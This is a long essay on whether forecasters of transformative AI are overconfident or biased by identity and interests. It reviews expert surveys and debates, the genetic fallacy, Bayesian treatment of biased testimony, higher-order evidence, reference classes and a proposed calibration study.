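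An advocate who thinks AGI is likely by 2036 is therefore more confident than most of these experts, but the experts do give it a real chance of arriving by then. An advocate who expects AGI in twenty years expects it a year earlier than the median superforecaster, who said 2047. Someone who is sure that AGI won't arrive this century disagrees with the panel more than either advocate does.

The consensus forecast also shifted by 13 years between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys. A forecaster could have disagreed with most experts in 2022 and roughly agreed with them in 2023 without changing her mind, so a study that sorted people by their distance from the consensus would classify the same people differently depending on when it ran.

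The conspiracy research has a similar limit. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* points out that researchers in this field tend to ask about claims with no evidence behind them, which makes it hard to separate traits specific to conspiracy believers from those of anyone who is wrong. With AI, nobody yet knows which side is wrong. The second finding, that believers think most people agree with them, doesn't obviously fit advocates either, since Aschenbrenner thought that only a few hundred people understood what was coming.

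### What AI experts believe and which terms they know

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10% of those invited. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents rated how much they agreed with nine statements about AI and how well they knew certain terms from machine learning and from AI safety.

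The respondents' answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that we can switch off if it misbehaves, and thought others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Many respondents didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, were less likely to agree that we can always just turn AI off (15%, compared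 with 41% of the others).

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Another of the four safety terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", comes from a 2004 paper by Yudkowsky, so the quiz partly measured how much time people had spent around one community. A critic of that community could know its main arguments well without knowing its jargon.

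Judging by the percentages, the sample included only about eight AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the survey. They knew the terms and were very worried, so they could account for a good part of the correlation.

The survey contains some indirect evidence about identity. Beliefs that signal group membership tend to come in sets even when they have no logical connection, as opinions on guns and climate change do in America. Most of the beliefs in Field's clusters are logically connected, since anyone who thinks AI will have no goals of its own has good reason to expect that it won't resist being switched off. The statement that some AIs may have welfare that matters morally is a better test, because it has little to do with danger. Agreement with it barely correlated with the other beliefs. Two hostile camps should also split over whether safety work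 wastes time, but only 17% agreed that it does, and people in industry rejected the claim most firmly. These respondents look more like people with two theories of AI than members of two tribes, though public arguments, where people call each other "doomers" and "accelerationists", may attract different people.

Field also asked respondents to read a short extract by one of four writers, including Aschenbrenner and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and then rate the statements again. The respondents' views hardly changed, but a few minutes' reading shouldn't change an expert's mind much, whether or not she is protecting a group.

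### Eight weeks of argument

A much longer attempt took place in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree in advance what evidence would count. It followed the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 persuasion tournament, in which experts and superforecasters argued for months without converging much. At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't understood each other or hadn't tried hard enough.

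The researchers therefore recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried. Nine of the unworried group were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped choose the worried group. The participants debated online for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views during it. The median time spent on the project was 80 hours in the unworried group and 31 in the worried group.

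The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Unworried group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could state the other's best arguments fairly well. One unworried participant even imitated the other side's irritation and accused his or her own group of "smug dismissiveness".

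Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, so some were willing to change their views. But three of the six said this was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that seems to have come from the debate, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

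The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. A good crux has to be both informative and uncertain. For instance, a worried participant might give a 20% chance to some reassuring event, after which she would put the risk at 6.2%. If it didn't happen, she would put the risk at 29.7%. Her current estimate has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is:

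0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Arithmetic explains some of this apparent stubbornness. Anyone who starts with a very low estimate must expect most evidence to leave it very low. A person who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%.

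Some well-known topics turned out to have little bearing on the disagreement between the two groups. The unworried group gave a 20% chance that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, and the worried group gave 10%. AI has since solved several famous problems. But both groups had said that this would hardly affect their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and the worried group expected to become slightly less worried if it happened.

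The sides disagreed more about timing and how the world works than about whether AI would become powerful. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the unworried group said 2450. They gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the unworried group. The unworried group assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group thought more about what had happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. These are the kind of prior beliefs Tappin and his co-authors have in mind, and they are enough to explain why honest people could still disagree after eight weeks.

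One result fits the identity explanation better. For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median worried participant would put the risk at 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their views by 2030, and at about 32% if they didn't. The median unworried participant would go to 1%, ten times the starting figure, if superforecasters changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants were mostly treating their peers as a source of information, since people whose judgement you trust probably have good reasons when they change their minds. That seems right to me, but it also means that each group could keep its view for years because everyone in it is waiting for someone else to change first.

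### Who has changed their minds since

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel twice, about nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade (such as credit cards), 8 is a technology of the century (such as electricity), and 9 is a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture).

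| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, roughly halving the gap between them. This is more convergence than the eight weeks of debate produced, though the questions are too different for a strict comparison. The shift also fits what the unworried participants said in 2023, that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. If superforecasters had been defending low estimates out of pride, we would expect them to have moved less than everyone else. Individual changes were noisy, however, with 15% of participants raising their answers by more than a full point and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

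Advocates revise their views too, as Kokotajlo's changing dates for AGI show.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how an audience's views changed after hearing an advocate in person. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. Before and after the event, 89 audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if nobody restrained its developers. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%.

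| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% |

People who had heard the arguments before changed their estimates least. They may have had a position to defend, or they may have already taken the arguments into account. Two of the ten experts (20%) lowered their estimates, but we can conclude almost nothing about experts from such a small group whose members rated their own expertise.

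Attendees, especially newcomers, also became more confident in their estimates. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It could equally be overprecision, since an hour of argument about an unprecedented event gives little reason to be much more confident in a number. The audience had chosen to attend, one of the researchers was the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

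None of these researchers asked advocates or sceptics how much their friendships, reputation or sense of identity depended on their view of AI. Their work therefore doesn't test whether identity explains either group's confidence.

### What each side stands to lose

Kahan's theory at least points to people who would lose a lot by giving up a belief, since they should protect it most. Advocates and skeptics of transformative AI both have something to lose by changing their minds.

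| | Advocates | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI safety researchers and forecasters have less to do if transformative AI is far off | Some academics have built careers on the view that current methods will fail |
| Equity | Staff and investors in AI companies lose money if progress stalls | Owners of businesses that AI could replace lose money if it doesn't |
| Status | Being early and right | Being the sensible person who didn't fall for the hype |
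| Community | Friends and colleagues who share the urgency | Colleagues who find talk of AGI embarrassing |

People on the same side of the debate can have different interests. A shareholder in an AI company benefits if people think AI will be powerful, but not if they think it will kill them and therefore ban it. A safety researcher's job is more secure if people think AI will be both powerful and deadly. Ordinary people also have a reason to hope the sceptics are right, because they don't want to lose their jobs or be killed.

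Doubt about AI can confer status as easily as belief can. One of Field's respondents dismissed an extract that extrapolated from past trends, saying that "Anyone with a scientific brain" knows you can't do that. This makes scepticism a test of whether someone is a proper scientist, much as Aschenbrenner made belief a test of whether someone was among the few who understood.

Kahan's theory also depends on mistakes having no personal consequences, which isn't true for some people in this debate. An ordinary citizen can be wrong about climate change and lose nothing, but an investor who is wrong about AI loses money, and a forecaster with a public record loses standing. For them, the wish to be right competes with the wish to fit in. The pressure to be right is weakest for claims about extinction or the distant future, because nobody can settle them soon enough to damage the reputation of those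 who were wrong.

Field's survey offers a small test of whether beliefs about AI follow financial interests. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in industry agreed more than safety researchers did that others overstate the catastrophic risks (3.57 against 1.57), as their jobs would lead you to expect. But they agreed least that existing methods can produce AGI (2.29, against 3.57 for safety researchers and 2.40 for academics), although many of them presumably stood to gain if it were true. The survey included only about 14 people from industry, so these results are far from conclusive. People also choose jobs that suit what they already believe, so even a perfect match between beliefs and pay wouldn't show which came first.

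## When a speaker's bias bears on the argument

If someone proved that an advocate expects transformative AI partly because of her friends, her job or her shares, we should take that into account, especially if we have to take much of her case on trust. But it wouldn't show that transformative AI is unlikely to come soon.

### Explaining an error before finding one

Someone who rejects a claim only because of how a person came to believe it commits the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) illustrates this with the Nazis' smoking bans. The Nazis' opposition to smoking is no reason to think it harmless, because overwhelming evidence unrelated to them shows that it is harmful.

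C. S. Lewis called a common form of this mistake Bulverism, after an imaginary boy named Ezekiel Bulver. In a passage that Worldview Bulletin reprints, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he need never refute anybody, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain what caused the error. One of the attacks Alexander complained of, that people fear AI only because they are male, is almost exactly what Bulver's mother said. An advocate who says that sceptics are just afraid of losing their jobs makes the same mistake.

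Lewis called this "Bulverism", and argued that we should check whether a claim is wrong before explaining why someone believes it. If a man adds up his accounts and finds that he has a lot of money in the bank, we can find out whether this is wishful thinking only by doing the sum ourselves, not by studying his psychology. If his total is wrong, we can then ask whether wishful thinking caused the error. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) quotes, Lewis complains that people now skip the sum and go straight to explaining how their opponent "became so silly". A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes another line from the essay, which says Bulverism tries to show "that the other man has causes and not reasons".

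It makes sense to ignore a speaker's motives when we can check the argument directly, but nobody can yet calculate when AGI will arrive. In Read the Sequences' *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky discusses the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. The dream no longer matters because experiments have thoroughly confirmed the structure. Where the evidence is less clear, Yudkowsky thinks we should consider where ideas come from, and distrust people with untrustworthy motives unless they can offer arguments that stand without their authority. By that standard, it is fair to ask about the motives of anyone who gives a date for AGI, including Yudkowsky.

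### What can be checked without trusting anyone

When Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he worked for Anthropic and had an interest in making its AI look good. That interest didn't matter in judging whether the proof was correct, because outsiders could and did check every step by computer. When Anthropic's staff say that AI has made them four times as fast at coding, outsiders can't check, so the staff's interests and their ability to judge their own speed both matter.

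Alpöge's proof is an argument and the staff's report is testimony. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, explains that a speaker gives an argument so that listeners don't have to take her word for it. An argument's validity doesn't depend on who makes it. With testimony, the speaker's word is the only reason to believe the claim, so we have to ask whether she is competent, sincere and fair. A conflict of interest is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, though it doesn't make her claim false.

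Few forecasts of AI rest purely on argument or purely on the speaker's word. Facts that the speaker left out can also defeat most arguments about the future. Aikin gives the example of a group of young people with book bags on a college campus. They are probably students, until we learn that they are wearing visitor badges. Similarly, an advocate can show an accurate graph of rising test scores without mentioning the tests on which AI has barely improved, and a sceptic can list real errors without mentioning that newer models no longer make them. We can check the evidence they present, but we are trusting them to have looked for facts that would undermine their conclusions.

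An outsider can check the calculations in the model behind the dates in *AI 2027* but has to trust the forecasters' choice of inputs. Knowing that the forecasters lean towards early dates is a good reason to try other inputs, but not to recheck the multiplication.

### How much a biased speaker's word is worth

Bayes's rule shows what bias does to testimony. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. An advocate tells him it will. She offers no argument, and he knows that if it were true, she would say so 90% of the time. What he needs to know is how often she would say "soon" if it were false. If we call that f, his new probability is:

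(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × f)

| How often she would say "soon" if it were false | His probability if she says "soon" | His probability if she says "not soon" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, she is equally likely to say "soon" whether or not it is true, so her statement gives the listener no evidence and he stays at 20%. If he had trusted her and moved to 69%, discovering her bias should bring him back to 20%. This only removes what her statement had added. It is not evidence against transformative AI, though such a large drop may feel like it.

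His probability would fall below 20% only if she said "soon" more often when it was false than when it was true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, calls such a source "anti-reliable" and thinks such sources are rare. One of his few examples is a teenager determined to disagree with his parents about everything. Wishful thinking is merely unreliable, like a toy that answers questions at random, and we learn nothing by reversing the toy's answers. A critic who cites advocates' bias as evidence that AI will disappoint has to show that the advocates are anti-reliable, which is much harder than showing that they are biased.

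The middle row is probably more realistic, since few people would say the same thing whatever the facts were. In that row, hearing the advocate say "soon" raises the listener's estimate only from 20% to 27%, but if she said "not soon", he should lower it to 6%. People tell us more when they say something that goes against their leaning. If Kokotajlo does lean towards early dates, his decision in 2025 to move his median date for AGI from 2028 to 2030 was more informative than an equal move to an earlier date would have been. The same goes for Marcus's admission that he couldn't promise AGI won't arrive within ten years.

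The number of speakers who share an opinion can mislead a listener. Ten advocates like the one in the middle row would raise the listener from 20% to about 94% if each had reached her opinion independently. If nine of them got it from the tenth, he should stay at 27%, as if he had heard only one. It also matters who chose the speakers. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that a juror can reasonably discount an expert witness because a lawyer chose him, even if the witness is unbiased. A journalist can likewise choose a speaker to get an alarming or soothing quotation about AI.

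Nobody knows f for any real advocate. The best available guide is how often her earlier claims that something would happen soon were false, although her record on benchmarks may be weak evidence about AGI. If a critic accuses her of bias without estimating its size, she could belong in any of the three rows.

### When it is fair to raise someone's interests

Walton (2008) argues in *Personal attack in argumentation* that questions about a person's conduct or motives are sometimes relevant, although logic textbooks used to treat any attack on the speaker as a fallacy. He also warns that such attacks are "inherently dangerous". His earlier work with Erik Krabbe explains how he would distinguish relevant attacks from fallacious ones.

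Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, imagine Wilma, who argues that people exaggerate the problem of acid rain. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. They think Bob's point is useful, especially if Wilma hadn't mentioned her board seat. But if Wilma had said instead that acid rain was a serious problem, Bob could have called her a hypocrite for helping to run a coal company. She is open to attack whichever side she takes. Krabbe and Walton call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after the scholar who pointed it out to them.

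The heads of AI companies face suspicion whatever they say about AI's risks. If they say that AI could kill everyone, critics accuse them of advertising how powerful their products are, or ask why they are building it. If they say that AI is safe, critics accuse them of protecting their sales. Sceptical academics can face similar suspicion. If they dismiss AI, they can be accused of defending their life's work, and if they come round to it, of chasing grants.

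Krabbe and Walton argue that a charge of bias should shift the burden of proof without ending the discussion. Bob may ask for better evidence than Wilma's word, but it must be possible for her to provide it, for example by citing an independent agency's investigation. If an AI company backs up its claims with outside tests, a critic should address those tests instead of continuing to talk about its share price. At least in discussions meant to resolve a disagreement, Krabbe and Walton reject the claim that someone is so biased that nothing she says could count. They also reject attempts to exclude people for lack of experience, as when a grandfather dismisses his grandson's views on a country because the boy has never been there. "You have never worked at a leading AI lab" is a fair reply to someone who claims to know what the labs are doing, but it doesn't answer an argument.

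Even fair questions about motives have a downside. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack effective even on people who recognize that it is irrelevant. Aikin describes an experiment in which people read a balanced article about nanotechnology, some with insulting comments underneath. Those who already had an opinion became more extreme after reading the insults. He also warns against concluding that opponents who resort to insults must have no better arguments. Someone who draws that conclusion has usually just been insulted and is in a poor state to judge. Aikin advises leaving the speaker out of the discussion whenever there is another way to test the claim.

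### Evidence about one's own reasoning

The advocate herself has a different problem from her listeners. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) imagines a junior doctor who diagnoses a patient, prescribes a drug and then learns from a nurse that he, the doctor, has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's illness, yet he should be less sure of his diagnosis. The nurse's report is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is rather than about the subject itself.

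In a stranger case, Christensen imagines solving an easy logic puzzle and then learning that his coffee contained a drug. The drug makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, though they feel normal. The other 20% are immune. He thinks he should lose most of his confidence in his answer even if he is immune and his reasoning was flawless. He can't argue that his answer is obviously right and so he must be immune, because people affected by the drug say the same thing. He has to set his own reasoning aside, at least partly, and the statistics alone give him about a one-in-five chance of being right.

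A friend who worked through the same puzzle without drinking the coffee can stay as confident as before. This is what makes higher-order evidence unusual. If research showed that advocates of transformative AI are overconfident, each advocate would have a reason to be less sure, however good her arguments were. A bystander who had checked those arguments himself would have much less reason to change his mind, unless the research applied to him as well.

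How far the advocate should adjust her estimate depends on the size and direction of the bias. If people with records like hers are right 70% of the time when they say 90%, she should move towards 70%, but that finding gives her no reason to drop to 10%. Correcting a bias can also mean raising an estimate, as when a forecaster has consistently expected too little sunshine. Most of the scored forecasts of AI benchmarks since 2022 were too low, so forecasters who correct for their own errors might have to expect faster progress, although people who urge them to be humble don't usually mean that. *AI 2027* is an exception, since events in 2025 moved more slowly than its scenario.

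Often the only evidence of bias is an account of where the belief came from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, some philosophers think a religious believer has reason for doubt when she realises that she would have believed something else if she had grown up elsewhere. An AI researcher could similarly realise that she would have believed something else if she had joined a different lab, and a sceptic could realise the same about his university department.

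But what causes a belief can also justify it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. "You only expect AGI soon because you work at an AI company" could similarly mean that the advocate has seen what the newest systems can do, or that she has spent five years among people who all agree. Both may well be true of the same person. We can't tell from the remark how much each contributed, so we can't use it to decide how far to discount her opinion.

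### Seeing bias in other people

Ballantyne asks what would entitle us to dismiss someone who disagrees with us as biased. A good method is to point to something that usually distorts judgement. Suppose the man next to you at a school music contest insists that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without first assuming that Kirsten was better. The easiest method is to assume that we are right and infer that, since the other person is clever and well informed, bias must explain her mistake. This is a bad method because it would let us dismiss anyone about anything.

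Ballantyne then supposes that Aksel's father is also a professional judge of such contests, trained to avoid favouring his own students. It is no longer clear that the father is biased. So before we dismiss someone, we should look for things that might have corrected a bias as well as things that might have caused it. Ballantyne doubts that many people do this. An advocate who publishes numerical forecasts and lets others score them is a bit like the trained judge, and so is a sceptic who bets money on his view. Critics who list an opponent's incentives seldom mention such safeguards.

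People also look much harder for bias in others than in themselves. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot, and Ballantyne reports that Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross confirmed it in direct tests in 2002. One explanation he gives is that we judge other people by what they do but judge ourselves by looking inward, which doesn't reveal most biases. Another is that we assume we see the world as it is, so we think something must be wrong with a well-informed person who disagrees. In one study, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than supporters of the decision did. A third is that we like to think well of ourselves. In a survey from the 1970s, 94% of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

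Pronin and a colleague tried to remove the bias blind spot by letting people read or hear what others had been thinking, but participants still saw more bias in others than in themselves. Later research suggests that some of the effect may come from how people interpret the survey questions, so it may be smaller than it first appeared. But other experiments have found that people sometimes overestimate how biased others will be, which is another reason to distrust our confident diagnoses of bias in others.

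Knowing about biases doesn't reliably help. Ballantyne compares us to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen. Lack of oxygen impairs her judgement but leaves her feeling fine, so she needs an instrument to detect it. Psychologists recommend arguing against one's own first opinion, but people who try hard at this sometimes end up more convinced that they were right. Ballantyne concludes that we can dismiss our opponents as biased less often than we would like, and so should be less sure of our controversial opinions. A critic who accepts this can still accuse advocates of bias, but would want some evidence that he is less biased than they are.

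### Whether to defer to experts

If we can't dismiss the people who disagree with us, perhaps we should move towards their opinion. Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally accurate in the past, but tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. He thinks each should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. Philosophers call this view conciliationism.

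Gregory Lewis, a doctor, defended a strong form of modesty in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). He thinks that on most questions we should give hardly any weight to what we personally find convincing and should adopt something close to the consensus of the relevant experts, since an opinion isn't more likely to be true because it is ours. We can still keep track of two probabilities, the one our own reasoning suggests and the one we hold after considering what everybody else thinks. We can argue for the first in discussions, but we should act and bet on the second.

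Yudkowsky attacked this sort of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which came out the same year. He thinks the consensus is hard to beat where people are rewarded for being right, as in the stock market, and much easier where they aren't. He had believed the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he felt vindicated by what happened when it changed its policy. In another of his examples, a standard light box hadn't cured his wife's winter depression, so he filled their home with far more lights than doctors recommended, and it seemed to work. Opponents of modesty also say the reasoning behind it leads to absurd conclusions. People who are dreaming usually think they are awake, but this doesn't oblige someone who is awake to believe there is a one-in-three chance that she is asleep.

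Modesty also gives its advocates a reason to doubt it, since many philosophers reject it. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen admitted that he was probably "a bit more confident in Conciliationism" than conciliationism allows.

Past forecasts give some support both to trusting one's own judgment and to deferring to experts. Yudkowsky's forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad was better than those of the superforecasters and the experts, so deferring to people like them would have made it worse. But if he had deferred to mainstream scientists in 1999, he would not have expected nanotechnology to transform the world by 2010. It is also unclear whom a modest person should defer to now. The AI researchers in Grace's surveys gave dates decades apart depending on how the question was worded, and nobody rewards them for accuracy, so Yudkowsky would not expect their consensus to be hard to beat.

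The dreamer and drugged coffee cases seem to point in opposite directions, but they differ in whether people can check their own state. Someone who is awake can do so in ways a dreamer can't, such as reading a page twice and finding the same words on it. The person with the coffee has no such check, because being immune feels the same as being drugged. Yudkowsky is right that some people can know they are more reliable than the experts, but they can't know it from a strong feeling of seeing further. A long record of scored forecasts could give a forecaster an independent check, as an oxygen meter does for a pilot. Without such a record, Gregory Lewis's advice is safer.

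People who are modest about their own insight need not ignore AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, and someone who adopted that estimate could reasonably spend her career preparing for AGI.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Critics often try to avoid judging the advocates' arguments by asking how similar claims have turned out. They compare forecasts of transformative AI to religious prophecy. In both, a godlike being will arrive soon, and humanity will enter paradise if it prepares properly and perish if it doesn't. People have made many such predictions, and they have failed.

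Advocates reply that the critics chose this reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a base rate, because it gives the answer they want. They argue that a physicist who warned in 1942 that atomic weapons were coming would also have sounded like a prophet, as would a doctor who said in January 2020 that a new disease might kill millions. An Aztec official in 1519 might have ignored reports of strangers in giant boats because his priests' predictions had so often been wrong, but the Spanish would still have conquered his empire.

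The choice matters a great deal. Suppose we find 100 prophecies of the critics' kind, all of which failed. A simple rule for estimating the chance of the next success is to add one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases:

(0 + 1) / (100 + 2) = about 1%

Suppose we also find 20 warnings by specialists about a technology they were working on, four of which came true:

(4 + 1) / (20 + 2) = about 23%

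These counts are invented. Suppose recent progress in AI is five times as likely if AGI is close as if it isn't. By Bayes's rule, the 1% becomes about 5% and the 23% becomes about 60%. Two people could agree completely about the evidence from AI and still disagree about whether to expect AGI, because they started with different lists.

Neither side's list is a fair sample. The advocates' three cases were included because the disaster happened, and a fair count would also need the physicists and doctors who warned of disasters that never came. The critics' list groups claims by how they sound instead of by the evidence behind them. A prophet who cites a revelation and an engineer who cites ten years of measurements may both promise paradise, but that doesn't make them equally likely to be right. The critics' list also could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because no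 one would survive to record it.

The record of past AI forecasts, perhaps the most natural reference class, depends on what was being forecast. Forecasts of human-level AI have failed since Herbert Simon's in 1965, while most benchmark forecasts since 2022 have been too cautious. A forecaster should probably use the recent record to predict next year's benchmark scores. For AGI, she should give more weight to the older record because it concerns the same kind of claim.

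Some advocates reject every comparison because nothing in the past was as intelligent as the AI they expect. This is a fair reply to sceptics who argue that AI will take decades to change the economy because electricity did. Electricity couldn't do research or manage a factory, and an AI that could might spread faster. But if no past case is relevant, advocates can't cite the atomic bomb, the Aztecs, or the agricultural and industrial revolutions either. That leaves them with a chain of reasoning about something that has never happened, which is a poor basis for being nearly certain. Likewise, a sceptic who says that AGI is too unlike anything in history to forecast can't also be nearly certain that it won't come.

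The training that helped Tetlock's volunteers included looking for similar past events. Most of their questions had fairly obvious comparisons, but AGI does not. A forecaster can still list several classes of past events before checking how any of them turned out, ask an opponent to add one, and report the full range of resulting estimates. If the estimates run from 1% to 23%, a decision to quote only one end mostly reflects the speaker's own view.

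## How the bias could be measured directly

Much of the evidence about advocates' overconfidence comes from students, programmers, economists and people who chose to answer a survey. Researchers could instead recruit advocates and sceptics and give them the same tests. Most of the methods already exist, and the hardest part would be finding enough separate questions.

### The same forecasts from both camps

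The most direct study would give advocates and sceptics the same list of questions and count how often their 80% ranges contain the outcome. The researcher would assign people to the two camps based on their public statements before a fixed date, so that nobody could switch camps after seeing the results, and then pair each advocate with a sceptic of similar training, job and forecasting experience.

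The two people in each pair should also be about equally famous. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.33 between fame and overconfidence among Tetlock's political experts. If the advocates were regular podcast guests and the sceptics were obscure professors, a difference in overconfidence between them might only reflect fame. A third group, of experts with no public position, would show whether either camp's overconfidence is unusual.

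Carlini's readers made inaccurate forecasts partly because they didn't know what AI could already do. The researcher could tell a random half of each camp the current value of every quantity they are asked to forecast, and let the other half rely on memory. The difference in overconfidence between the two halves would show how much of it comes from outdated knowledge.

Coverage alone is easy to game. Someone who gives four absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one will be right 80% of the time. So participants should earn money according to a rule that also penalizes width, such as the interval score. For an 80% range it is:

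Interval score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome misses it

Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 65, a range of 40 to 60 scores 70, which is its width of 20 plus ten times the 5 points by which it missed. A range of 30 to 70 scores 40. With a factor of ten, people do best by choosing a range that leaves a 10% chance of the outcome falling below it and a 10% chance of it falling above.

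If the advocates' ranges contained 60% of outcomes and the sceptics' contained 80%, the critics would be right that advocates are too certain, and more so than sceptics. If both contained 60%, the advocates would be overconfident, but no more so than the sceptics. The misses would also show whether each camp's forecasts tended to be too high or too low. Outcomes mostly below the advocates' ranges would be evidence of hype, while outcomes mostly above them would mean that even the advocates were too cautious.

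The main weakness is that people who agree to be scored may be more careful than usual, and the most overconfident may refuse. The researcher should report refusals by camp and compare participants' ranges with what they say in public in the same month.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster's 80% ranges really contain only 60% of outcomes, which is within the range that Del Negro's figures imply for economists. The researcher accepts a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a calibrated forecaster, and wants an 80% chance of catching this one (statisticians call this 80% power). The number of independent questions she needs is:

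n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 36

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. She would call the ranges too narrow if 24 or fewer of the 36 contained the outcome. A calibrated forecaster would get 24 or fewer about 4% of the time.

Questions about AI benchmarks aren't independent, though, because one better model usually raises the best score on most of them. Suppose the questions come in groups of ten, and hits and misses within a group have a correlation of 0.3. (That figure is only an assumption.) The researcher then has to multiply the number of questions by:

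1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

| Share of outcomes the 80% ranges really contain | Independent questions needed | Questions needed in groups of ten, correlated at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | About 60 |
| 60% | 36 | About 130 |
| 70% | 137 | About 510 |

If each year's benchmarks form one group of ten, collecting 130 questions takes thirteen years. Asking about more benchmarks in the same year hardly helps, because with a correlation of 0.3, a hundred of them contain about as much information as three independent questions. The five benchmarks in AI Digest's survey contain about as much as two, so the respondents' excellent 81% coverage is weaker evidence than it looks. Recruiting more people wouldn't fix this either, because one surprising model can make all their forecasts wrong at once.

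Comparing the camps with each other is even harder. The researcher would need about 80 independent questions per camp to tell 80% coverage in one from 60% in the other. Giving both camps the same questions helps if surprises affect their forecasts equally, but sceptics' forecasts tend to miss in a year of fast progress, and advocates' in a slow one.

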